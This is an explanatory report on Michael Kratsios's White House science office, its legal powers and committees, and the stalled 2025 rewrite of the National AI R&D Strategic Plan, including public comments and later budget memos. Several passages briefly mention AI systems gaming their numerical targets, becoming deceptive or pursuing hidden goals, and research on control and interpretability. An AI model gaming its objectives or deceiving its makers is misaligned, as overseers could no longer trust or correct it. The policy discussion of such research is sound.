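# Michael Kratsios's White House science office and the 2025 National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

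## Which offices and committees does Michael Kratsios lead, and how did he return to them?

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. OSTP advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across the federal government. It also maintains the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan (the research plan), which sets priorities for federally funded AI research. The Obama administration published the first version in 2016, the first Trump administration revised it in 2019, and the Biden administration revised it again in 2023. In April 2025, the government asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 version.

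How much a rewrite could change depends on his office's powers, which are narrower than "White House science office" might suggest.

### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the advisory structure that earlier presidents had kept at their own discretion. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a guide for members of Congress, lists the director's legal duties. The director advises the president on the technical side of national problems, judges how well federal research is going, and helps the White House Office of Management and Budget review every agency's proposed research spending each year. That review probably gives OSTP its greatest practical influence, since an agency that wants its programme in the president's budget has good reason to care about OSTP's priorities. Much of the remaining work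 is informal. Agency heads use the office as a sounding board, and its staff help when agencies disagree about who should lead.

Congress, not OSTP, appropriates money, and the agencies spend it. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested only $7.965 million and 33 staff positions for OSTP itself, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios. The office also uses fellows and people on loan from elsewhere, so the headcount somewhat understates its size. The same budget request includes $27 million for the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, now called CAISSI, and $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), less than half of what Congress gave the foundation for 2026. Kratsios can argue for raising or lowering these amounts, but he doesn't control either budget.

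OSTP also cannot regulate companies, so it cannot license an AI developer, fine one or order it to test a model. Kratsios (2026) told the House Science Committee in January 2026 that American innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", which Congress and the executive branch would have to provide together. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, does the government's testing under voluntary agreements with the companies. However, its staff have lately been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

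Kratsios is also assistant to the president for science and technology, a position that does not need Senate confirmation. It lets him give the president confidential advice and run the council that coordinates science policy across agencies. It also makes him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that Trump set up through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). President Biden's last OSTP director, Arati Prabhakar, held both titles too, but the director in Trump's first term did not, so Kratsios has a stronger formal position than that director had. The second title could make it harder for Congress to require his testimony. Blevins explains that the executive branch has argued that lawmakers cannot force close presidential advisers to testify,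 though several committees and the only court to address the question directly have rejected that argument. Kratsios has nevertheless testified in both chambers.

### The council and its AI committees

The coordinating body is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton created by executive order in November 1993. The president chairs it, and its members are the vice president, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads with large science responsibilities, and some other White House officials. The first-term Trump White House said that in practice OSTP oversees the work, and the current White House page, *National Science and Technology Council*, likewise describes the holder of Kratsios's two titles as leading it. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of its committees. The council has no research budget to distribute, so it mostly produces agreed strategies and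 shared priorities that each agency carries out with its own money.

One of those committees is the Select Committee on AI, a group of senior research officials from across the government that the Trump White House launched in May 2018. Its first leaders came from OSTP, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-shot military research. ExecutiveGov reported that the committee's original tasks were to advise the White House on research priorities that cut across agencies, consider partnerships with universities and industry, and find ways to open federal data and computing power to AI researchers. Kratsios, then a deputy assistant to the president, spoke for the committee at the launch. Its best-known product is the research plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*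 (2023), the last version, is a report by the Select Committee.

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee) sits below it but is older. The Obama White House set it up in 2016, with one co-chair from OSTP and one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its members are working-level specialists from the agencies who follow technical progress, share experience and do groundwork for more senior officials. That year, the subcommittee asked the council's computing-research group to write the first research plan.

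The National Coordination Office for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (the NITRD office) does the staff work. It has a director and permanent staff, and it supports the agencies that fund computing research. It publishes notices, collects comments and keeps the documents online, but it doesn't set policy. In the first half of 2025 it ran two public requests for comment on AI for OSTP, the one on the research plan and an earlier one on the AI Action Plan, the administration's much broader policy document of July 2025.

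This chain is only one of several. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, counts ten executive-branch groups with some role in overseeing federal use of AI.

Official pages show very little of what the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee have done since January 2025. The White House page on the council names AI as a priority but lists no committees, charters or committee chairs. The NITRD office's list of 2025 publications, on the same page as its *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), runs from a privacy research strategy in January to the comments on the research plan in June and includes nothing from either AI committee. OSTP's ten latest releases on the White House site, as of 29 October 2026, go back to May of that year. They cover technology agreements with Finland and Sweden and more than $5 billion for the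 Genesis Mission, the federal programme to apply AI to scientific research, but none come from the two committees.

These pages contain no meeting dates, no new charter, and no announcement that either committee has closed. The committees may be dormant, or they may meet regularly without publishing anything, which would be quite normal for groups of officials from different agencies. The lack of public information isn't evidence for either possibility.

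### What the 2020 act requires

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence bill, requires the OSTP director to establish or designate an "Interagency Committee" through the NSTC. The Select Committee took on that role in January 2021. Under the U.S. Code, the OSTP director co-chairs the committee with a representative of the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department. The director chooses the second co-chair, and that seat rotates every year. Kratsios is therefore a co-chair by law, although the official pages don't name the other co-chair.

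This committee, not OSTP alone, must write the research plan. The act gave it two years to produce one and requires it to update the plan at least every three years. The Biden administration's version appeared in May 2023, a few months after the two-year deadline, so the next update was due in May 2026. The section sets no penalty for missing that date, so Congress would have to enforce it by asking questions or using its control of budgets.

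The act also constrains what goes into the plan. It must set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will do seven things:

- choose the research areas that need federal leadership and investment
- support long-term funding for interdisciplinary work
- support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias questions
- make good datasets available
- provide computing facilities
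- support education and training
- coordinate the national network of AI research institutes

An administration has wide discretion over how much weight to give each of these, but a new plan that dropped safety or bias altogether would be hard to reconcile with the statute. The committee must also consider the views of universities, states and industry, which gives requests for public input like the one in April 2025 some statutory basis.

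Each year the committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget across agencies to the budget office and, within 90 days of the president's budget request, send Congress a report that breaks down the spending. The act separately requires the OSTP director to run a National AI Initiative Office as a point of contact, and the Commerce Secretary to appoint an outside advisory committee. The advisory committee's jobs include assessing whether the research plan is helping the United States stay ahead.

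The act's spending authorizations for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department ran only through fiscal year 2025, and members of the House have been trying to renew and amend it. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the briefing for a January 2026 hearing with Kratsios as the only witness, lists reauthorization as one purpose of the hearing. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, the bill would amend the 2020 act to give OSTP the new jobs of drawing up a prioritized list of federal datasets for public release and running prize competitions on problems such as chip design and AI interpretability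 (working out what happens inside a model). The summary mentions no change to the three-year rule for the research plan.

Only smaller measures have advanced so far. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026. It would amend the 2020 act to put the government's AI testing centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 later that month and also approved nine other AI bills, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. One of these, the CREATE AI Act, also passed 29–0 and would make permanent a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the testing centre's authorized funding to $100 million but withdrew it.

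These votes show that parts of the 2020 act have support in both parties, but they don't reauthorize it. As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

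### Kratsios's return and the division of AI duties in 2025

Kratsios first joined the White House in 2017 as a deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, coming from Thiel Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's firm. In 2019 he became U.S. chief technology officer, a post within OSTP that needs Senate confirmation, and in 2020 he also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Between the two Trump terms he was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. He returned with experience in both government and the AI industry, which one can see as expertise or as a reason for some caution about whose problems he knows best.

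Trump announced in December 2024 that he would nominate Kratsios to direct OSTP. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25, a wide margin for a Trump nominee that spring.

By then Trump had already signed Executive Order 14179. The order, dated 23 January 2025, gave three officials 180 days to write an AI action plan together: the assistant to the president for science and technology (the title Kratsios now has), the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The same three were to review what agencies had done under President Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked. The order did not assign each official a separate subject.

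The special adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. His post was new and did not require Senate confirmation, and he had no office like OSTP to support him. He and Kratsios co-chaired the president's council of outside science advisers. The national security adviser was Michael Waltz until May 2025 and then Marco Rubio, who also remained secretary of state. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the AI Action Plan when it came out that July.

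It's harder to say who did how much. The House Science Committee credits OSTP with leading the plan's development and says the office will oversee its implementation. Senator Ted Budd also described OSTP as responsible for carrying out the plan when he introduced Kratsios at a hearing in September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Both descriptions come from hearings where Kratsios was the witness, so their focus on his office isn't surprising. Still, they fit with how the White House is set up. Sacks had influence with the president and a public platform, while Kratsios had the staff, budget review and council of agencies needed to follow up on a long list of tasks.

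This arrangement didn't last. For about eight months of 2026, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, ran White House AI policy and directed the agencies involved, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October, the AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Kratsios was still director of OSTP that month.

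## What did the 2025 request for information ask, and what did respondents answer?

### The plan from 2016 to 2023

The research plan changed little over its first three versions. The Obama administration's version had seven strategies, and each of the next two versions kept the existing strategies and added one. In August 2018 the first Trump administration told the Select Committee on AI to update the plan. The committee asked for public comments, and agencies did their own review. According to the committee's 2019 text, nobody called for removing a strategy.

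The strategy added in 2019 covered partnerships between government, universities and companies. Kratsios, then deputy U.S. chief technology officer, said heavy investment by industry, universities and non-profits was making AI research "increasingly complex", according to Defense One's *White House Updates National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019).

The Biden administration asked for comments in February 2022 and received more than 60, most of them about either the ethical and social effects of AI or its safety and security. The National Science and Technology Council judged the eight existing strategies broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also reworded the first strategy, from "long-term investments in AI research" in 2019 (Computing Community Consortium, 2019) to "fundamental and responsible AI research" in 2023. The only other change to the eight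 titles was to replace "AI technologies" with "AI systems".

In plain words, the nine strategies of 2023 were:

1. Fund basic AI research for the long term, and do it responsibly.
2. Learn how people and AI systems can work well together.
3. Study AI's ethical, legal and social effects, and find ways to deal with the bad ones.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build datasets, computing facilities and test environments that researchers can share.
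6. Develop standards and benchmarks (common tests) for measuring AI systems.
7. Work out what skilled people AI research needs, and train them.
8. Do more research jointly with companies, universities and other partners.
9. Cooperate with other countries on AI research under agreed principles.

### The notice of 29 April 2025

The *Request for Information* (2025) on the new plan appeared in the Federal Register under the National Science Foundation's name, although the NITRD office ran it for OSTP. It asked how "the previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten" so that the United States becomes the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, whereas the 2018 request had sought ways to revise or improve the plan. The new plan was to cover the next three to five years and align with the AI Action Plan, which the administration was still writing.

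The public had a month, until 29 May, to comment. The NITRD office preferred two-page comments but allowed up to ten pages, and accepted one submission per person or organization. Each respondent had to state that the government could reuse the text without attribution, so it would be hard to trace a passage in any new plan to a particular comment. The office also promised to consider the comments it had already collected for the Action Plan.

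The notice argues that the government should concentrate on research that industry is unlikely to fund, because companies tend to fund work that brings returns soon. Some research brings returns late, or benefits the public more than whoever paid for it, and the notice gives national security, resilient infrastructure and scientific discovery as examples. As precedents, it cites neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), which came out of government-funded research before they had commercial value.

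This is a fairly standard case for public research funding, and few respondents had reason to dispute it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) that U.S. firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure, but thought some kinds of research would still be underfunded.

Almost anyone can claim that industry neglects their subject, because the argument leaves open which kinds of research it covers. CNAS used the notice's phrase "long-term investment with uncertain commercial payoffs" to argue for federal work on evaluating highly capable AI. Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, applied the same reasoning to safety testing. It pointed out that shareholders press companies to launch quickly and that smaller developers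 can't always afford thorough tests.

The notice gives twelve examples of research the government could prioritize. Four are about the technology itself: new algorithms and mathematical foundations, hardware and architectures "beyond deep learning", systems that can reason and adapt in changing conditions, and AI that acts on its own or controls a physical body. Four are about particular uses: scientific discovery, national security and critical infrastructure, cyber operations, and government services. The other four are high-risk, high-reward research in areas that matter for competitiveness; standards, security and reliability; infrastructure for researchers; and AI and education that support American workers.

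### How the notice compares with the nine strategies

| 2023 strategy | Closest wording in the 2025 notice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Algorithms, mathematical foundations, new hardware | Kept, without "responsible" |
| 2. People and AI working together | "Human-AI interaction", as one example of high-risk, high-reward research | Kept, but much less prominent |
| 3. Ethical, legal and social effects | None | Missing |
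| 4. Safety and security | "AI standards, security and reliability"; "robustness in dynamic environments" | Reworded, without "safety" |
| 5. Shared datasets and test environments | "Infrastructure support" for AI researchers | Kept in general terms, with no mention of datasets |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | "AI standards, security and reliability" | Standards kept, with no mention of benchmarks |
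| 7. The AI research workforce | "AI systems and education supporting American workers" | Reworded, with more weight on workers in general |
| 8. Partnerships | A separate request for "novel mechanisms for research partnerships" | Kept, outside the list of examples |
| 9. International collaboration | None | Missing |

The clearest additions are national security, cyber operations and government services, none of which had its own strategy in the 2023 plan. Other items were already covered in Strategy 1 of that plan, which had sections on better hardware, more capable robots and general-purpose AI, and discussed laboratories in which AI-controlled robots design new drugs and materials. The notice gives some of this work more prominence and justifies it by competition with other countries.

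The gaps need careful interpretation because the 2023 plan is a finished document of about 40 pages, while the notice lists its priorities in one long sentence, introduced with "may include, but are not limited to." Still, brevity probably doesn't explain the absence of ethical, legal and social research, which had been in every version since 2016, including Trump's own, and which the 2020 act requires the plan to support. The absence of international collaboration is less surprising, since the Biden administration had added that strategy only two years earlier.

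### The missing word "safety"

The fourth strategy in both the 2019 and 2023 plans was titled "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". The 2025 notice instead uses "AI standards, security and reliability". It never uses the word "safety", and it mentions risk only in the phrase "high-risk, high-reward".

In the 2023 plan, safety means preventing a system from producing new harm, and security means monitoring the system's integrity. The main problem is deciding how much testing is enough before deploying a system that behaves unpredictably or that nobody can fully explain.

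The part on building safe AI calls for tests that can keep up with larger models, formal verification (mathematical proof that software stays within set limits), and ways to check large systems made of many interacting parts. It also covers long-term dangers, including the existential risk that might come with artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like ability) and specification gaming, in which a system learns to hit its numerical target without doing the task.

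The part on securing AI covers attackers who might tamper with training data, alter an image in ways no person would notice, or compromise the few software tools that most developers use. One of its open questions is how to measure "goal alignment", roughly whether a system is pursuing the goals its makers intended.

Most of this would fit under the notice's phrase. The work on attackers is security research, and testing and verification are a large part of making a system reliable. Even specification gaming fits fairly well, since a system that games its target can't be relied on to do its job.

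Harm from a system that works exactly as designed doesn't fit the new phrase. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus to anyone who asks is reliable, and it may be perfectly secure against tampering, but it isn't safe. Existential risk has no obvious place under the phrase either. So the notice leaves room for most of the research in the fourth strategy, but not clearly for research on some of the gravest dangers.

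The drafters very probably left out the word "safety" on purpose, because they were asking how to rewrite a plan that uses it in a strategy title. The notice also dropped "responsible" and left out ethics, which makes an accident even less likely.

But we can't infer from the notice's vocabulary what the government would fund. The list also leaves out datasets, which doesn't mean the administration opposed them. Officials might even have chosen "reliability" to continue the same research under a less contested name. The notice also doesn't show who chose the wording. An NSF clearance officer signed it in support of the NITRD office, which was acting for OSTP, so it is weak evidence of what Kratsios himself thought. Whatever the notice left out, the 2020 act still requires the plan to support safety research.

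The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, publicized the request the next day in *Accelerate AI-Driven Innovation* (2025), under a heading that listed standards as a potential priority for federal research.

### What respondents wanted

The NITRD office published the comments in June 2025, after removing duplicates and submissions that didn't address the request. The comments page gives the total as 333 (NITRD), but the office's listing of that page, dated 11 June, gives 332 (NITRD). Either total is about five times the number of responses in 2022 and about 3% of the 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. The responses below come from organizations that also published their views themselves. They were chosen because they disagree, so they can't show what most respondents thought.

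Of these, *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticises the 2023 plan most sharply. ITIF is a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology. It accepted the plan's range of topics but complained that the plan read as an effort to prevent harm, as if benefits would follow once the risks were managed. A safe system can still be useless or too awkward for anyone to adopt, so ITIF wanted the government to revisit all nine strategies with "unlocking AI" as the guiding goal.

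ITIF's example was a tool that the Veterans Health Administration was piloting to give health information to veterans with diabetes. If the agency decided that reliability mattered most, it would find many techniques that might help, such as better document search, filters for invented facts and warnings about uncertain answers, but very little research on which of these makes the most difference. ITIF thought the federal government should fund that research. It also asked for research on producing new data, including how much AI-generated text developers can mix with real text before a model gets worse.

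ITIF had a point about the tone. The 2023 plan opens by saying that the nation "must first work to manage its risks" in order to seize AI's opportunities. But much of its first strategy is about making AI more capable, and its claim about safety is more modest than ITIF suggested. The plan argues that doubts about safety would hold back adoption, which doesn't imply that safety is enough. The veterans' example also slightly weakens ITIF's case, because research on what makes a medical tool reliable would fit in the strategy on safety and security.

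Partnership on AI wanted to keep all nine strategies, largely because they had lasted through administrations of both parties. It also wanted the safety strategy to say explicitly that "robustness", a term in the notice, covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It argued that existing tests for language models didn't properly measure how reliable agents were or what they cost to run. It also asked for more research on audits, certification and other ways of checking AI systems. Neither group asked the government to delete a strategy, so their disagreement was mostly about the plan's purpose.

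The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, raised alignment directly. In IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, it warned that as AI systems become more autonomous "they may become deceptive or even misaligned", meaning that they might pursue goals their makers never intended. It proposed four research goals:

- stronger security, reliability and capability testing for AI models
- secure supply chains and infrastructure
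- ways to monitor what adversaries' AI can do
- work on evaluating and securing groups of interacting AI agents

None of the four headings contains "safety" or "alignment". IAPS also cited its survey of experts on 105 areas of "reliability and security" research. A group worried about deceptive AI could evidently make its case in language much like the notice's, although it is unclear whether officials would read "reliability" as broadly as IAPS did.

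In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's narrower *Response to Request for Information*, Hopkins and Inglesby (2025) supported the nine goals but wanted the safety strategy rebuilt around threats that could do enormous damage, above all biological ones. They thought safety and security should become a core function of federal research, informed by findings from the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing unit was then called. They wanted any restrictions to apply only to national security threats, so that American research could keep up with foreign rivals.

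This would cover the virus example, which "reliability" leaves out. An administration preoccupied with competition was also probably more likely to accept it than a general appeal to safety. But the restrictions would not cover harms that don't threaten national security, such as bias in a hiring tool.

Companies asked for broad research funding, federal leadership on standards and more public-private partnerships, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025). Support for government safety work came from at least one industry group as well as from non-profits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked the government to keep backing the AI Safety Institute, according to an article on the website of the think tank R Street.

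The Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer scientists, worried instead that money for AI might come at the expense of the rest of science. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium (2025), which helped write the response, the association argued that AI can amplify research in other fields but can't replace it, because researchers in those fields generate the data, pose the questions and check the answers. It said the government should therefore keep funding the whole range of disciplines, including the social, behavioural and economic sciences.

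University researchers gain from that advice, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it. Programs that predict protein shapes, for example, learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. The association also had a practical reason to worry, because when the request came out, NSF was already ending grants that didn't match its new priorities. An open-source tracker listed hundreds of cancelled awards, some for AI research, according to FedScoop's *White House seeks input to revise national AI research and development plan*.

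## How does the research plan relate to the AI Action Plan, and what became of it?

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan through Executive Order 14179, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped President Biden's AI order. Congress requires the research plan, so the government has to keep updating it no matter who is president. The Action Plan covers data-centre permits, technology exports, federal purchasing and much else, while the research plan covers only government-funded research.

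The AI Action Plan and the research plan are easy to confuse because the government worked on both in the same months. The NITRD office asked the public about the Action Plan in February 2025 and about the research plan in April. The Action Plan came out in July and recommended that OSTP lead work on a new research plan. The administration evidently wanted the Action Plan to set the direction and the research plan to fill in the research details.

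### The Action Plan's instructions for the research plan

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by a Washington think tank, counts 103 recommendations in the Action Plan. The one that calls for a research plan is easy to miss because the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) puts it in a list that is mostly about giving researchers access to computing power. The recommendation's stated purpose is to "foster the next generation of AI breakthroughs".

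Two other passages specify what the research plan should contain. Under the first, which covers the science of AI, the government should prioritize "theoretical, computational, and experimental" research, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The aim is to keep the United States ahead in discovering fundamentally different ways of building AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The April notice had included a similar request, for hardware and architectures "beyond deep learning".

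The other passage is about interpretability, control and robustness, and it is much more specific than anything in the notice. It starts from the problem that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", a line that Insurance Journal (2025) quoted. Engineers know in general how a large language model works, but they often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. Each kind of research tackles a different part of this:

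- Interpretability research could show, for example, which internal features of a model led to an answer.
- Control research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits, and to correct or stop it, even when it does things its makers didn't expect.
- Robustness research tries to make systems keep working properly under difficult conditions. The Action Plan singles out adversarial robustness, which means withstanding people who are deliberately trying to make a system fail, perhaps with a doctored image or a carefully worded prompt.

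All of these are standard topics in AI safety research, although the Action Plan justifies them mainly by military need. An unpredictable model is hard to use in defence or anywhere else lives are at stake. The military justification is narrower than the one in the 2023 plan, but much of the research would be the same. For example, a method for detecting that a model is pursuing a hidden goal would be as useful in hospitals as in the military.

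The Action Plan proposed to advance this work through a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and through the forthcoming research plan. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed both but repeated the think tank's call for work on interacting AI agents.

The DARPA programme has gone ahead. In June 2026, DARPA (2026) published a list of research challenges for an effort called AI Forge, with guidance from NSF and the Commerce Department's testing unit. The list draws partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officials from across the Pentagon. DARPA describes the focus as "security and reliability", almost the same wording as the April 2025 notice. This somewhat supports the idea that officials would continue at least part of the old safety research under a less contested name.

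### Has the government published the research plan?

The plan apparently hasn't been published. As of 4 December 2026, it wasn't among the ten newest items on OSTP's page on the White House site, which go back to 22 May. The NITRD office's page of public comments still states that the plan "will map out" federal research over the next three to five years. The April 2025 request is still at the top of NITRD's list of its AI working group's activities. Someone has evidently updated that page since late September, because it uses "SI" instead of "AI".

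On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so a new plan could have a different title and be slightly harder to find. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government's renamed policy site, didn't mention a research plan under either name in mid-October. This doesn't completely rule out a quiet release elsewhere, but the government had promised the plan in public and had little obvious reason to hide it.

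This revision has taken 19 months since the request for comments, already longer than the last two. The Biden administration took 15 months to go from its request for comments to publication, and the first Trump administration published less than a year and a half after its instruction to the Select Committee. The legal deadline passed in May 2026. On these pages, neither OSTP nor the NITRD office gives a reason for the delay.

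The delay is a little surprising, because the Wilson Center found that the administration's record was strongest where an agency only had to issue a document. The center judged that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed 7 of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and there wasn't enough public information to verify the remaining 33. Some harder recommendations from the same list as the research plan have also progressed. NSF reports that its shared pool of computing power and data has supported more than 600 research teams.

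Perhaps the research plan wasn't a high priority. When Kratsios summed up the Action Plan for Congress in January 2026, he named removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, but not research. Officials may also have decided that other documents already served the plan's purpose.

The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), published on 20 August, refers to "the AI plan OSTP still owes", but this is a different plan. The administration had just published a national security strategy for science and technology, with a list of critical technologies that included AI. According to MeriTalk, the strategy promised that OSTP and the National Security Council would coordinate "technology-specific strategies or plans at the next level of detail". The Next Web inferred that one of these would be about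 AI. Such a plan would probably concentrate on national security, and it wouldn't by itself replace the research plan that the 2020 act requires, so OSTP seems to owe both.

### The documents that set priorities in the meantime

Each year OSTP and the White House budget office send agencies a memo on research priorities for the next budget. These memos may well influence agencies more than a research plan would, since agencies have to consider them when they ask for money. In September 2025 Kratsios and Russell Vought, the budget office's director, put AI and quantum computing at the top of the list in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

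The memo for fiscal 2028, also called NSTM-5, came out on 21 July 2026. Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, tell agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as "a central R&D priority". Under that heading they ask for four kinds of work:

- research that uses AI as a new scientific instrument, where there is a clear reason why the problem needs AI
- foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences
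- scientific datasets, including the negative results that researchers often abandon
- automated laboratories in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, interprets the result and tries again

The April 2025 notice didn't mention datasets, but they got their own section a year later, which is a good reason not to read too much into what the notice left out.

The memo's argument about industry also resembles the notice's. Kratsios and Vought don't want the government "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", so they steer it towards work that companies are unlikely to pay for. This makes sense for commercial chatbots, which companies fund heavily. It is a weaker reason to leave out safety research, since CNAS and Partnership on AI had argued that companies underinvest in parts of it. The memo never mentions AI safety, interpretability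 or adversarial robustness. An agency could probably fit some of this research under the memo's headings for mathematics and computer science, but the memo gives it no particular reason to.

The Genesis Mission began with an executive order on 24 November 2025. It brings together federal agencies, companies and the Energy Department's national laboratories, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists challenges that include work on nuclear threats and on understanding software for national security. Most of the programme, however, is about using AI rather than studying it. For example, a chemist could use it to discover a better battery material without anyone learning why the model produced that result.

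It may also be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded. In the same memo, Kratsios and Vought complain that the government spends about $200 billion a year on research and comparatively little on learning which ways of funding it work best. They want agencies to build the capacity to find out, but until agencies do, it would be difficult to check a claim that scientific productivity has doubled.

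The memo is an annex to *Science: A New Golden Age*, an OSTP report on reforming American science as a whole. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes the report's proposals, which include supporting individual scientists over established institutions and relying less on slow peer review. The memo gave the agencies with the largest research budgets 90 days to explain how they would change their practices. These changes could disrupt how federal money is divided among scientists and projects, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026). On 8 October the White House followed with what it called the "Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century", and Kratsios spoke at a summit with the same name as the report.

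The August strategy, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), gives safety-related research a clearer place. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires OSTP to produce such a strategy after each National Security Strategy. The 2026 strategy makes AI and autonomy one of three battlefield priorities, alongside undersea and space technology. Its appendix lists 12 areas of AI, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security", as The Next Web reported. The list omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the strategy says its lists aren't comprehensive.

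The strategy leaves budget priorities to NSTM-5, the memo that guides agencies' next budget requests. Interpretability is on an official list of critical technologies but is not in that memo.

### How much of a research plan do these documents cover?

The closest substitute is probably NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a spending report that also serves as the annual report to Congress that the 2020 act requires. It came out in May 2026, more than halfway through fiscal 2026, a year after the budget request it describes and about nine months after the act's deadline.

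The report's six areas of AI research follow the old research plan surprisingly closely. Its security section includes work to make AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer. Like the April notice, the report doesn't use the word "safety" in its description of AI research.

| 2023 strategy | Closest coverage in the later documents |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Next-generation AI in the spending report; mathematics and computer science in NSTM-5 |
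| 2. People and AI working together | Human-AI collaboration in the spending report |
| 3. Ethical, legal and social effects | Very little; the spending report mentions free speech, "American values" and reducing AI risks |
| 4. Safety and security | Interpretability, control and attacks on AI in the spending report and security strategy; no AI safety priority in NSTM-5 |
| 5. Shared datasets and test environments | The spending report, and NSTM-5 in more detail |
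| 6. Standards and benchmarks | The spending report |
| 7. The AI research workforce | AI skills in the spending report; scientific talent in general in NSTM-5 |
| 8. Partnerships | Wide coverage, especially of partnerships with industry |
| 9. International collaboration | Partnerships that promote American-led standards in the spending report; work with allies in the security strategy |

The missing plan arguably matters little for datasets or partnerships, since agencies have plenty of guidance and the earlier plans didn't come with money of their own. It matters more for ethical, legal and social research, which the act names and the new documents barely touch. The act also calls for goals and metrics for AI research across agencies, and a one-year budget memo is a poor substitute for those.

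### The July 2026 hearing and the research budget

Kratsios defended the administration's approach before the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026, the day after the report and memo came out. He said more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and called it "the crown jewel of American AI for science", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Republicans presented the mission as essential to staying ahead of China, but the committee split along party lines over funding and research priorities.

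*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that lawmakers questioned Kratsios about cuts, and that he said overall federal funding for research was set to fall in 2027. He emphasized reform more than money, arguing to the committee that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower" and so needed "new focus and reforms". One could accept that argument and still object to the cuts, since a better way of choosing grants doesn't replace the money needed to fund them.

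The figures in this dispute measure different things. The spending report's $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026 is a request, which is what the president asks Congress for. An appropriation is what Congress lets agencies spend. The $5 billion is a commitment, which is an agency's promise about how it will use money it has or expects to get. It doesn't add to the total research budget, and agencies might have spent some of it on similar work anyway.

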